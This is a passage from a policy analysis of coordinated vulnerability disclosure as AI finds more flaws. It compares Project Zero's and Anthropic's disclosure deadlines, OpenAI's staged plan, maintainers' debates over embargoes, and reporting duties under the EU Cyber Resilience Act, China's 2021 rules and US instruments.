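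These three cases don't show how often embargoes fail. They became known because secrecy failed, while an embargo that holds ends in a routine update that few people write about. The PHP team published 15 CVE entries between 1 July and late October, but only two flaws became widely known. The cases also don't show what would have happened without secrecy. If Calif had published in August, attackers would have had about ten weeks to use a flaw that the team did not yet know how to fix.

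In these cases, embargoes were most fragile where the code was public, since a visible fix can reveal the vulnerability within minutes or days. The period just before a release is also risky, because many organisations know the date by then and one person's misunderstanding, like Calif's, can break an embargo that has held for weeks.

### Two finders shorten their deadlines

On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter disclosure windows for reports sent from January. The details below also draw on Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

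| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure window | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 days now. From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest |
| Extensions | None, apart from rare exceptions such as past hardware flaws | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing, longer for unusually hard repairs |
| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
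| Wait after a fix | None beyond the fixed window | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
| Silence from the maintainer | The same deadline applies | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
| Findings no human has reviewed | No separate rule | New policy does not apply |

Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline but changed when it publishes the details of flaws that vendors fix in time. Until November, it published them 30 days after the fix. It now publishes them on day 90, so users have only five days to install a fix released on day 85, but 70 days to install one released on day 20. Once the window falls to 30 days, users will have only ten days to install a fix released on day 20.

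Silvanovich gives three reasons. First, attackers find flaws faster with language models, so several parties, some of them hostile, are more likely to know of the same one. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch very quickly. Project Zero now treats the interval between patch and attack as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect" model, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Third, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed or deserves a few more days.

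Vendors had warned Project Zero against a sudden change, mainly because publishing unfixed flaws would arm attackers while companies were still learning to work faster. They also feared that engineers would put Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones with no deadline. Some vendors might give up on a deadline they could not meet. In the planner model of disclosure, a vendor that will miss a deadline still hurries, because its users are losing more each day. A vendor that has given up would not hurry, so a deadline that is much too short could do more harm than the model predicts.

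Project Zero accepted enough of this to shorten its disclosure window in steps. The schedule gives companies more than a year to prepare for the 30-day window, which should help those that can hire people or automate their testing. It does little for volunteers, who will have no more free time in 2028 than they do now.

### Whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws because, in Silvanovich's view, severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. She adds that the team reports only substantial flaws. Anthropic reports many kinds of flaws and gives maintainers 15 more days for the less severe ones.

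Each position makes sense for the finder that holds it. If attackers are equally likely to find two flaws, a day's delay on the worse one still harms users more, so a project with a long queue should fix it first. Separate deadlines encourage that. They also give maintainers a reason to dispute the rating, because Anthropic generally defers to them in a disagreement, and calling a flaw "medium" gains them 15 days. Since maintainers have rated Claude's findings as serious much less often than Claude has, the 45-day window may cover many flaws that Anthropic first reported as urgent.

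Anthropic's reasons otherwise resemble Project Zero's. It argues that the old disclosure windows were based on the assumptions that people would write every fix and that two finders would rarely discover the same bug, and it believes neither still holds. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate.

Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, although Project Zero considers such a wait pointless. If a vendor fixed a serious flaw on day 29 of a 30-day window, Project Zero's 2028 rule would make everything public the next day, while Anthropic would normally hold the details until day 59. The extra month does nothing against an attacker who can read the patch with a capable model, but it may slow one who would only copy published instructions. Nobody has measured how many attackers still rely on published instructions.

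### What the exemption leaves out

Anthropic's new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from its OSS Scanner service. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings. It is sensible not to give maintainers a deadline for a claim that may be false. But Anthropic has sent most of its reports to maintainers without human review, so most of them could fall outside the tightened policy.

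Anthropic has also missed its existing 90-day deadline for publishing some serious flaws, and is now giving the maintainers 30 more days. This leniency may well have protected users, but it also gives maintainers reason to doubt the next deadline, and a deadline changes a vendor's behaviour only if the vendor expects the finder to keep to it.

In return for the shorter deadlines, Anthropic promises to suggest a patch or temporary defence where possible, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. Project Zero has no pacing rule. It mostly reports to large vendors with paid staff, who need one less, but each report starts its own fixed deadline, even when several arrive in the same week.

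### How the PHP repair would have fared

The PHP flaws are a hard case for testing the new windows. In the table, the 71 days run from Calif's report on 11 August to the release on 21 October.

| Window | Deadline | PHP's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 September | 41 days late |
| 45 days | 25 September | 26 days late |
| 60 days | 10 October | 11 days late |
| 90 days | 9 November | 19 days early |

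A finder applying Anthropic's 30-day deadline with the usual 14-day extension would have published 27 days too early, though Anthropic could have allowed more time because the repair was complex. Project Zero's announcement describes rare exceptions, but its examples are hardware flaws, whereas PHP is software.

A deadline might have made the team faster before August, when much of the delay came from a committee that couldn't choose between imperfect fixes. A fixed date can settle that sort of argument. From August, however, the Foundation had several people working on the problem full time, eventually at weekends and around the clock, and needed outside funding to do it. A 30-day limit at that stage would mainly have exposed websites to attack.

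Waiting for a CVE number can also use up most of a 30-day disclosure window. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks, according to comments that Willison quotes, so Craig-Wood releases fixes with a placeholder for the number.

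### OpenAI's staged plan

In June 2025, before its rivals' recent changes, OpenAI announced a policy on reporting flaws in other people's software because it expected AI systems to become much better at finding them (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). The *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in open-source and commercial products, including those that AI agents find.

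In October 2026 OpenAI added a proposal for critical flaws that affect many products at once, based on its two months of work on PHP. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix to older versions, for example, while a hosting company tests a temporary defence.
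3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw early based on each organisation's protective role, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. The responders would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it or the fix stalled.

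Early notice helped in the PHP case. The team behind Laravel, a popular PHP framework with its own hosting services, was working directly with the Foundation to build the patched versions into its systems quickly. Customers of such a service don't need to install anything. But each stage also adds people who could leak the details. OpenAI presents this process as a model, with PHP as its main example, though the PHP embargo broke two days before its planned end and the fix needed a second attempt despite the testing in the first stage.

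The process also takes a lot of work. OpenAI says the PHP bugs are among "several significant vulnerabilities" it has already found, and it expects similar findings to rise sharply. A response that involves the White House and keeps developers working through weekends may be feasible for a handful of flaws a year, but not for the thousands of findings on Anthropic's dashboard. OpenAI has left open how long the private period should last and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views. It also asks how to repair old versions that no longer get updates, and whether governments should ever use a flaw to patch systems that they own but can no longer log in to.

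### Should AI-found flaws be secret at all?

Some maintainers think that even 30 days is too long. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud platform OpenStack, opened the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He was tempted to assume that if one person finds a flaw with a language model, others can too, and to stop embargoing such flaws. He also worried that AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot to draft a secret fix might help someone else find the flaw. He offered no evidence that this had happened. If he is right, maintainers should avoid using AI tools to fix embargoed flaws, even though Anthropic expects those tools to make faster repairs possible.

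Secrecy also takes up the project's time. Stanley wrote that his projects, which allow at most 90 days, had processes "bursting at the seams" from trying to manage the flood in private. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that this work can delay the patch itself. He would refuse embargoes for AI-found flaws and fix them quickly in public, since one hostile user of a similar model is enough to cause an attack. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux kernel developer, replied that he was increasingly treating such flaws as public already. Another participant pointed to similar moves by the kernel project and by developers of the software that translates internet addresses.

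How much faster a public repair must be than a private one depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws. By the exposure formula given earlier, a flaw that takes 45 days to fix in private leaves users exposed for about 13 days if attackers take 60 days on average to find it, so a public repair would have to take less than about 13 days to do better. If attackers take 1,000 days on average, a public repair would have to take less than about one day. This comparison slightly favours publicity because it counts a day when one attacker knows the flaw the same as a day when all of them do. PHP's publicly known flaw in October took about four weeks to fix, which is longer than either limit.

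The main opponent in the thread was ROI AI, a company that sells AI analysis tools. It argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones help attackers and add pressure. It had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports and said that nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that overloaded maintainers often no longer bother to reject bad reports, and suspected that he was arguing with a marketing bot. OpenStack's silence is poor evidence that duplicates are rare. After OpenStack made one of the reports public, ROI AI said it would not have sent that report if it had known this would happen. A project that refuses secrecy may therefore lose some reports, which matters much more if nobody else would soon report the same flaw.

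At a retreat in June, Valsorda argued that curl was going too far by closing its reporting channels for a month, but by the time he published his essay, he could no longer find an argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users. He thinks attackers probably have as much difficulty as defenders in picking out the real flaws from a model's output, so secrecy gains little. He acknowledges that not everyone can run the strongest models yet, but expects freely available ones to catch up in one to three months. By that estimate, a flaw that only a leading model can find might stay hidden for about as long as the deadlines finders now set, while one that older models can find may have no safe period.

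Red Hat defends embargoes. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI discovery cannot replace a process that depends on people and trust. Red Hat has a commercial interest in advance notice, since it has to prepare fixes for many versions of Linux before its customers are attacked. Yet Clemens Lang, whose report of duplicate findings during embargoes became the main evidence for abandoning them, works on Red Hat's cryptography team. His observation and Fox's argument conflict less than they appear to in the thread. Duplicate findings are a reason to shorten embargoes, but Red Hat's customers would still need a fix on the day an embargo ends.

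## Laws that already require vulnerability reports

Google and Anthropic chose their disclosure windows and can change them. Governments have begun to set deadlines too, but most apply to software makers. The broadest, in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, applies only once attackers are using a flaw.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires now

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which means most software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation products have their own rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026 also excludes software that runs remotely and that people only access. An app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application is not. SharePoint software that organisations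 run on their own servers would therefore count, while Microsoft's cloud version probably would not.

Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. It binds the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under its own name, even free of charge. A manufacturer has to report an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that attackers are known, on "reliable evidence", to have used against somebody's system without the owner's consent. It does so in three steps:

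1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and anything users can do to protect themselves.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report on the severity of the flaw, the repair and, if known, the attacker.

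Article 14 sets no deadline for fixing a flaw. The final report on an exploited flaw is due two weeks after the fix, even if the fix takes six months, although the authorities can ask for an update in the meantime. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to reduce the risk. The Act sets no specific deadline for this, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the authorities may tell users themselves.

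The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets an attacker put malicious code into a product's updates. The final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. A flaw found in a company's own testing is not an incident, because nobody has compromised anything. In *CRA Reporting*, a guide by the security firm Compass Security, Brombach (2026) advises manufacturers that they do not have to report flaws found in audits or internal inspections.

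The PHP2Shell flaws show how late this duty begins. Three groups had reported the problem to the PHP team by the end of August 2026. If Article 14 had applied by then, nobody would have had to file a report, because there was no evidence of an attack. The millions of attempts that Cloudflare counted in October would not have triggered the duty by themselves, because a failed attempt does not exploit anything. A company that sold a product containing PHP would have had 24 hours to report once it had reliable evidence that somebody had broken into that product. Under the Commission's guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard explains it, a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

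The duty covers old products as well as new ones, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the guidance extends it past the end of a product's support period. A manufacturer does not have to report an attack it knew of before 11 September 2026, but it must report one it learns of later, even if the flaw is years old.

The duty to report therefore depends on what the manufacturer knows. A company that searches its stored network traffic for past attacks, as the honeypot researchers did, may have to report a vulnerability that a competitor would not have to report if it never searched. The Act reduces this disincentive to search by providing that reporting does not in itself increase the reporter's liability.

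A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Read literally, the article on fines does not apply until 11 December 2027, like most of the Act, so the reporting duty would have no penalty of its own for its first 15 months. In Laube and Böhme's model of breach reporting, a regulator that could not impose fines would have to audit every firm to make reporting worthwhile. Large vendors will probably report anyway, because they expect to deal with the same authorities for years.

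### Who sees a report

Manufacturers file through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that acts as coordinator in the country where the company makes its security decisions. ENISA normally sees it at the same time. The CSIRT then passes it without delay to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, and gives the authorities that enforce product rules the information they need.

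A report of an actively exploited flaw in a product sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national teams as well as ENISA. If each of the 28 had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 25%. The leak would do less damage than if the flaw were unexploited, because at least one attacker already has it, but many other attackers could still start using it.

The Act allows for this risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the first CSIRT may hold a report back from the others. The danger of passing it on must outweigh the benefit, ordinary restrictions on handling must be insufficient, and at least one of these conditions must also hold:

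- The manufacturer expects to release a fix or guidance within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the CSIRT has to pass the report on.
- The report contains enough detail to build an attack.
- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the other teams to protect people.
- The CSIRT learned of the flaw as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way, and the parties have not yet agreed to disclosure.

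A CSIRT may also withhold a report from another CSIRT that has been hacked or cannot keep secrets, and it may stop using the platform if the platform has been hacked. It is not required to do either.

Even when one of these grounds applies, ENISA receives the full report unless the manufacturer indicates in its 72-hour notification that the case is particularly exceptional, for example because attackers have used the flaw in only one country or because passing on the details would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then gets only an outline until the CSIRT releases the rest.

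Companies have to type each notification into a web form because the platform currently has no interface for automated filing (Markovic 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform can also mark the second report overdue too early. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, it sets the due date for that report 48 hours after the company files the first. A company that files the first report two hours after learning of an attack will see the second marked overdue at hour 50, which is 22 hours before the actual deadline.

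ENISA has not published how many reports the platform has received. Its first report on trends is due to a group of national officials by September 2028. The Commission has to assess the platform for the European Parliament by the same month. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the 24-hour rule helps.

### Open-source projects

The Act has a separate category called open-source software stewards. These are legal persons, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use. The PHP Foundation appears to be one.

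A steward has to write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities when they ask, and encourage its developers to report flaws voluntarily. From 11 December 2027, it also has to report actively exploited flaws, but only to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. It has to inform users only about severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for development, such as a project's build servers. Stewards cannot be fined for breaching the Act.

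An unpaid individual such as Nick Wellnhofer is neither a manufacturer nor a steward under the Act. He did not supply libxml2 as a business, and a steward has to be an organisation. The companies that build libxml2 into products sold in the EU have the duties instead. The legal burden therefore falls on those with paid staff, as the economic models imply it should, but the Act does not require these companies to pay the volunteer.

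### Voluntary reports

Anyone may report any flaw in a product to a CSIRT or to ENISA. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and reporting puts no new obligations on the finder. But they may deal with compulsory reports first. The Act requires a CSIRT to tell the manufacturer about an outsider's report only if the report concerns an exploited flaw or a severe incident. For other flaws, finders have to rely on the CSIRT's general role as an intermediary under a different EU law.

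The platform does not accept voluntary reports yet. ENISA plans to add them in a later phase, and for now tells anyone who is not a manufacturer to contact a national CSIRT directly. An outsider who files on the platform may have the report marked "invalid".

This delay may be fortunate, because if finders could bulk-report unexploited vulnerabilities found by AI to the platform, CSIRTs would take on the triage that maintainers cannot keep up with.

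### Repair duties from December 2027

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 and matters more than Article 14 for AI-found flaws. Manufacturers will have to fix flaws "without delay" in relation to the risks they pose, provide free security updates, test their products regularly and keep a list of each product's main components. They will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or less if people are expected to use the product for a shorter time.

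After releasing a fix, the manufacturer has to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. If it considers publishing riskier than waiting, it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This optional delay is closer to Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch than to Project Zero's new rule, which allows no extra time.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, has to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it also has to share the relevant code or documentation. A company in Apple's position, with its own modified copy of libxml2, would have to send the maintainers its security fixes. Publishing the modified copy with little explanation, as Apple did, would be a poor way to meet this duty.

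Importers and distributors will have a smaller duty. If they learn of a flaw in a product they sell, they must tell its manufacturer without undue delay. If the product poses a significant security risk, they must also tell the authorities.

The reporting duty in Article 14 covers products sold before 11 December 2027, but the Act's other requirements apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The manufacturer of a router bought in 2025 may therefore have to report attacks on it within 24 hours but have no duty under the Act to repair it.

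### An AI scan finds 500 flaws

Suppose a company that sells a home router in the EU uses an AI model to scan the router's software. The model finds 500 flaws, and the company's engineers confirm them all. Of these, 380 are in the company's own code and 120 are in 15 open-source libraries. Nobody has exploited any of them. The table shows what the Act requires. The right-hand column applies to routers that the company first sells on or after 11 December 2027.

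| Who is owed something | Now | From 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA and the national CSIRT | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maintainers of the 15 libraries | Nothing | A report of each of the 120 flaws, with any fix the company has written |
| Users | Nothing | Free updates without delay, and a public description of each flaw once it is fixed |
| Future buyers | Nothing | A router with no known exploitable flaws |
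| Everyone, if attackers start using one of the flaws | A warning to the authorities in 24 hours, a notification in 72, a final report 14 days after a fix, and notice to affected users | The same |

If the company learns at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that attackers have used one of the 500 flaws, its warning is due by 9:00 on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April. It does not have to report the other 499 flaws. If attackers used flaws at the rate VulnCheck found among Anthropic's published flaws, the company would have to report about two of the 500.

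The later duties are much heavier, but the Act sets no number of days for "without delay". If the company can fix 50 flaws a month, it needs ten months to fix all 500. Because the duty depends on risk, the company has a good argument for fixing the worst flaws first and leaving minor ones until last. A single 30-day deadline for every flaw would not allow that. The ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws is stricter, but it covers only flaws that an attacker could use under practical conditions. curl's maintainers rejected most of the AI reports they ruled on because the bugs did not matter for security, so far fewer than 500 flaws may block the company's sales.

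A company that knows about flaws in its product has a harder time selling it, so it might prefer not to scan for them. The Act partly prevents this by requiring regular tests, but it does not specify which tests, so a company could choose ones that find fewer flaws.

The libraries' maintainers might be the worst affected. The 120 flaws come to a manageable eight per library, but if 50 companies ship the same libraries and run the same model, each maintainer could receive 400 reports about eight flaws. The article that requires these reports doesn't exempt flaws that somebody has already reported or limit how many reports a company may send at once. Unlike most AI reports, though, many of these should come with a fix, because each company also has to protect its own customers.

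If an outside finder had run the scan, it would have no obligations under the Act, now or in 2028. Anthropic is an outside finder when it scans other people's software. But from December 2027, the Glasswing partners Microsoft, Apple and Cisco will have to tell maintainers what they find when they scan libraries that they build into their own products.

### China's rules of 2021

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies issued rules on software vulnerabilities in July 2021, which took effect that September. A company that provides network products in China must report a flaw in them to the ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report includes the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. The company must also tell the suppliers of any affected components, arrange a repair and inform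 users.

If the router company were subject to these rules, it would have to send the ministry 500 reports by the end of the second day. If it fixed 50 flaws a month, the ministry would hold descriptions of at least 250 unfixed flaws throughout the first five months.

The rules also limit publication. Finders may not normally publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they may not publish tools made for exploiting it. They also may not share an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's provider. A Chinese researcher may therefore report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft, but not to CERT/CC in the United States for coordination. As written, the rules encourage outside finders to report flaws to vendors and the ministry but do not require them to.

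In practice the line may be less clear. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging library used worldwide. The engineer followed coordinated disclosure practice by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. Chinese media reported that China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

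Critics mainly object that the reports the ministry collects support state hacking. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports from its database with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft argued in its 2022 threat report that the growing use of previously unknown flaws by groups based in China probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules.

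Cary and Del Rosso's evidence is stronger than Microsoft's because it shows a route by which intelligence officers could see the reports. Neither they nor Microsoft traced a particular flaw from a company's filing to an attack. The increase Microsoft saw could have other causes, including better detection and the skill these groups already had before 2021. Still, an intelligence service with early access to the reports would have little reason to ignore them. If a flaw took 45 days to fix, the service would know the details for about six weeks while users had no protection.

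In an October 2023 open letter, more than fifty security experts raised a similar worry about the EU's 24-hour rule. They warned that it would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which the agencies could misuse or lose to hackers. The final Act kept the deadline. It requires strict need-to-know handling where no fix exists, but its reporting articles do not forbid intelligence agencies from using what the CSIRTs receive. The main protection is that the Act requires reports only of exploited flaws, so the EU's list will be short and some attacker will already know each flaw on it. That protection would disappear if the EU required reports of every AI-found flaw.

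### The United States

No general American law requires anyone to report an unexploited software flaw. Several federal instruments deal with parts of the problem.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs flaws that the government finds or buys. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws to an interagency board, which weighs telling the vendor against keeping the flaw secret for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. The charter favours disclosure but has exceptions, including for flaws the government obtained under confidentiality agreements. The process is a policy, not a statute, although Congress requires an annual report on it. According to the first public figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had considered and kept secret in earlier years. The figures did not include the number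 it still kept secret.

Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI is finding so many. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle if agencies' own AI tools brought it thousands. The case for keeping a flaw also weakens as other people become more likely to find it. RAND estimated that a secret exploit lasts almost seven years, but that estimate dates from a time when finding one took rare skill.

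The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is closer to a breach law. It directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and in 2025 CISA delayed that rule until May 2026. Reports must describe any flaw the attackers exploited, so CISA could learn of some of the same flaws as ENISA, but from victims rather than vendors. The law does not cover flaws that AI has found but nobody has used in an attack.

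CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited, each with a CVE number and a clear remedy. In a November 2021 directive, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw within a set period, normally two weeks for new ones. Private companies can use the list to decide what to patch first, but it does not bind them, and vendors have no duty to contribute to it. It is the only one of these instruments that directly addresses the patch gap.

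The CVE catalogue, which much of the system relies on, has a weak legal basis because no statute created it. The non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999 with federal funding, and in April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it by 11 months. The catalogue was still receiving new entries in October 2026. The EU's own vulnerability database has a basis in law, and ENISA is to add exploited flaws to it once a fix exists, if the manufacturer agrees. NIST, which runs a companion database that adds detail to CVE entries, asked in August 2026 how to modernise it. In response, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* called for rebuilding the whole CVE system.

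The main federal action on AI-found flaws in 2026 is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July under an executive order on advanced AI. Hsiao (2026) writes in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse* that it is meant to coordinate how people find and patch flaws in open-source code and critical infrastructure. SC Media (2026), in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, lists CISA and the departments of Defense and the Treasury among its members and expects Anthropic to take part. Gold Eagle does not order companies to patch flaws.

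At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters to finders because one of Gold Eagle's members also conducts military cyber operations. A company that submits a flaw would want to know whether the equities board might consider retaining it. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because finding more flaws is no longer the hard part.

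### Who bears the duties

The next table sets these instruments against the five reporting duties. A dash means that the instrument imposes no such duty.

| Instrument | Tell the maintainer | Tell an authority | Tell the public | Publish totals | Help with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, now | – | Manufacturers, exploited flaws | Manufacturers tell affected users | – | – |
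| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Manufacturers, for components | Stewards too, exploited flaws | Manufacturers, after a fix | – | Manufacturers fix their products and share component fixes |
| China's 2021 rules | Providers tell component suppliers | Providers, all flaws, two days | Providers tell users | – | Providers arrange repairs |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Agencies, if the board favours it | Agencies tell the board | – | Annual report to Congress | – |
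| CIRCIA, once its rule applies | – | Infrastructure operators, incidents only | – | – | – |
| CISA's exploited-flaws directive | – | – | – | – | Agencies install fixes |
| Gold Eagle | – | – | – | – | – |

Almost every duty in the table falls on organisations that make, ship or run the software. Only the US government has duties purely as a finder, under rules it wrote for itself that let it keep a flaw secret if its board decides to. Other finders have duties only when they also have another role, as Glasswing partners do when they ship a library they have scanned.

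These rules also don't require private finders to publish totals. Anthropic's dashboard and ledger are voluntary, as are the figures from Cloudflare and Mozilla. By November, Anthropic had confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, but this broke no rule in Europe or the United States. Deleting the list would not break any of the rules described here either.

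## Proposed obligations for AI-found flaws

Few of the reforms proposed in 2026 would require outside finders to report flaws. Their backers mostly want a better place to send reports, more money for repairs and more responsibility for software vendors.

Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cybersecurity policy in the White House under two presidents, made one of the broadest appeals in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She blames the large number of flaws on an industry that put speed ahead of secure design. She wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations to treat disclosure as a joint national and international effort, with faster fixes, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair. Her appeal assigns no one a specific task, so it is hard to see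 how anyone could be in breach of it.

Clive Robinson, a reader commenting under Schneier's post, complained that the article does little to resolve the problem. He also expects the problem to shrink to a trickle after a large initial clean-up, because AI is mostly finding old and familiar kinds of mistake. If he is right, a permanent duty designed for the initial surge would remain after the surge had passed. But programmers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in over 10% of its coding work. Legislators could allow for either outcome by giving any new duty a review date.

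The table below groups the more specific proposals under the five reporting duties. The last column lists the most plausible means of enforcement, since the proposers are often vague about how their proposals would be enforced.

| Duty | Proposal | Who would owe it | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the maintainer | Say whether attackers can reach the flaw in practice | Finders who use AI | Sending a report | Recipients refuse incomplete reports |
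| Tell an authority | A stronger federal clearinghouse | Nobody, since reports are voluntary | The finder's choice | Legal protection as a reward |
| Tell the public | A legal basis for the CVE catalogue | CISA and NIST | None | Oversight by Congress |
| Publish totals | Standard reports on what AI models can find | AI developers | A fixed date | Audits |
| Help with repair | Liability for flawed products | Commercial vendors | Harm to customers | Courts and contracts |
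| Help with repair | Paid maintainers | Vendors or taxpayers | Profits or a budget vote | Tax law |

### What should trigger a report

The proposals mostly leave out a simple duty to tell the maintainer, probably because finders want the credit and report most flaws anyway. Such a duty would still matter, because Anthropic has confirmed thousands of flaws that it has not yet reported. The work it would require depends on what triggers it. The table applies three triggers to Anthropic's open-source scans up to 2 November, assuming four hours per report and a 1,800-hour working year.

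| Trigger | Reports Anthropic would have owed | Work for the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 37,966 | 84 people for a year |
| A flaw that a reviewer has confirmed | 6,009 | 13 people for a year |
| A flaw that attackers have used | 2 | One day |

Raw findings are a bad trigger for a reporting obligation. An August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes an AI review system at Mandiant that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. These led to 12 CVE numbers, with another dozen cases still in disclosure, although the same system found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days for one client. Mandiant's consultants reproduce each attack and discard false positives before reporting anything. A law that required reports of raw findings would pass that work to volunteers.

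A duty that starts only when a flaw is exploited, as the EU's does, comes too late to prevent the first attack. Confirmation is the best of the three triggers, if the rule also gives large finders a deadline for checking findings their own models rate high or critical. The deadline would have to be long, since Claude rates most of its findings high or critical.

Deadlines for acting on a flaw could also depend on risk. In June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 directive that gave federal agencies fixed periods for patching exploited flaws. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), agencies now work out each deadline from how exposed the system is, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it could do.

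Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) proposes requiring reports of AI-found flaws to include reachability guidance, which explains whether an attacker could get to the faulty code in real use. Rapid7, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, also wants CVE records to show whether an AI has demonstrated a working attack and whether attackers could combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Existing rankings rely on past attacks, which may be a poor guide to what attackers can do with AI.

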